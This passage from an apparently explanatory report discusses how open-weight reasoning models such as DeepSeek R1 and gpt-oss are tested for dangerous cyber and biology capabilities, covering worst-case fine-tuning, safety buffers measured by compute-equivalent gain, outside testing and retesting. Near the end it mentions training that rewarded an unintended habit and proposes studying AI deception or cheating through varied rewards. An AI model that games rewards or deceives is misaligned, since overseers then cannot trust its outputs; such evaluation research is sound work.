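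The cyber result is some evidence that a small developer could not cheaply train a model to hack better than the leading developers' models. Most of gpt-oss's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and cyber training did little to fix them. But the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so a less thoroughly trained one might gain more. The group also had only 264 training challenges, none of which involved newly discovered real-world vulnerabilities.

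Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They did not give rival open models the same extra training, so gpt-oss may look more dangerous by comparison than it is. They also point out a weakness in comparing new models with existing open ones, since a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

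In R1's case, DeepSeek was ideally placed to run such a test. It had the recipe, and R1 was in effect V3-Base after intensive extra training in maths and code. It lacked only a frontier assessment of the result. Testing with public recipes can't anticipate a method that is still secret. An outsider who tested V3-Base with the best public recipe before R1's release would have found less capability, because OpenAI had not published its method. The outsider could have trained V3-Base on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a much weaker teacher than R1.

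A test with OpenAI's assumed budget would have cost more than three times as much as R1's reasoning training but far less than pretraining V3-Base, so DeepSeek could have afforded it. The DeepScaleR group could not have, but it would not have needed its own test if the developer of its starting model had published a worst-case result. Many cheap projects can rely on one test of the model they start from, provided that their methods are no better than the tester's.

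### Safety margins for later improvements

A developer can also leave room for improvements it can't foresee. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one currently considered dangerous.

To measure how large such improvements are, they defined the compute-equivalent gain:

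CEG = C′ / C

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is the computation needed to reach the improved score through training alone. If a new prompting technique makes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁴, its CEG is 5. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. They took these numbers from other groups' papers and have little confidence in any single one, but R1 fits very well with their overall conclusion that changes requiring little computation can improve a model as much as a great deal of extra training.

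The size of the buffer is hard to choose. R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 was about 40 points on AIME but only 12 on GPQA Diamond. A buffer based on GPQA Diamond's science questions would have been far too small for mathematics, and possibly for hacking, since a program can check the result there too. A buffer large enough for mathematics would have required caution with many harmless models. If DeepSeek had allowed for a CEG of 20, it would have had to treat V3-Base like a model trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5.

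A generous buffer would have made DeepSeek prepare for a large gain like R1's before it knew how to produce one. The buffer is easy to calculate, but it can delay useful models or burden them with unnecessary safeguards, and competitors who don't use one gain an advantage. A buffer also works badly with a test like Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and the next models always solved. Lowering the pass mark would not have given any warning, so testers would need to measure partial progress instead.

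Some developers have adopted the idea without giving much detail. Google DeepMind's framework provides for more frequent tests, or a different alert threshold, if progress suggests that its buffer is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework only 25% for how it accounts for later improvements, and raises questions about which improvements it considers and how it forecasts them. According to the review, reasoning models need particular attention because users can often get better results from them by using more computation on each answer.

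### Testing open releases and retesting old models

Outside institutes can test notable open models even when the developer has not, sometimes before the weights are public. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launching the model, and UK AISI and CAISI published their first results four days before that deadline. If the institutes had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, though it had no obligation to.

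*Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a more deliberate version of this, in which developers hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they can show that release is safe, just as security researchers often keep a vulnerability secret until the affected company has a patch. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary test but far too little for most defenders to prepare.

DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model, so an outside test could not have prevented anything, but it could have replaced a guess based on o1 with a direct measurement. The public got something close to that for biology in August 2025, more than six months after R1, when results from the gpt-oss study came out. For that study, the non-profit SecureBio tested R1-0528, an updated version of R1, on virology and other biology questions. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well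 as o3 and only 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a web browser. So the updated R1 was not far behind a leading closed model, even without extra training of its own.

Such tests cost little to run. Ten attempts on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones cost about $460 with GLM-5.2, and ten typical runs on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,700. Creating the tests is expensive, mainly because it takes experts' time. AISI built Zero Energy with help from a security company and the NCSC, and it will soon need a harder test.

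An outside test of a new release also goes out of date when someone publishes a better training method. Testers therefore need to train the strongest older open models with the new method and repeat the assessment. In the weeks after R1 came out, this would have caught the jump in small models. A tester could have repeated the s1 project's training, probably for less than $100, and then checked whether it had made the model more useful for cyberattacks or biology.

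Retesting can show defenders that an open model they had dismissed has become more dangerous, though it can't undo the model's release. If the model is closed, its developer can also strengthen the safeguards. Retesting is difficult because every new method or teacher could be applied to dozens of models, and a realistic biology trial with novices is expensive. The obvious compromise is to run cheap benchmarks first and reserve the full assessment for models that come close to a threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques work only on sufficiently large models, which is another reason to start with the few strongest.

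### What open reasoning models contribute to research

The openness that weakens early warning also lets outsiders study how reasoning models work. A university group can retrain an open model and read its full reasoning traces. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also relies on them for some of its safety research.

Much of what outsiders know about reasoning training comes from cheap experiments on open models. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues could check DeepScaleR's gains only because the weights of both DeepScaleR and its starting model were public.

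Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards are more directly relevant to misbehaviour, because the training strengthened the model's habit of writing code it could not run, which nobody had meant to reward. That habit is harmless, but other groups could study deception or cheating the same way, by training copies of one small model with different rewards and comparing their traces. Results from small models may not carry over to frontier models, but they can at least suggest what to look for.

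Whether these benefits justify a release depends partly on how much delay withholding a model would buy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this with an expression for the share of long-run harm from adversaries that remains if a developer restricts access:

F = λ / (λ + ρ)

λ is the rate at which adversaries would acquire the capability anyway, and ρ is the rate at which the model discounts future harm. Suppose ρ is 0.1 a year. If adversaries would otherwise need five years on average, λ is 0.2, F is 67%, and restricting access avoids a third of the harm. If they would need only six months, λ is 2, F is 95%, and it avoids just 5%.

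On this calculation, a short lag strengthens the case for open release. But the calculation counts harm from adversaries and protection by defenders separately, so it leaves out the possibility that defenders use the six months to fix a weakness before anyone can exploit it. A short delay could then prevent most of the harm, though it would achieve very little if nobody had tested the model and told the defenders what to fix.
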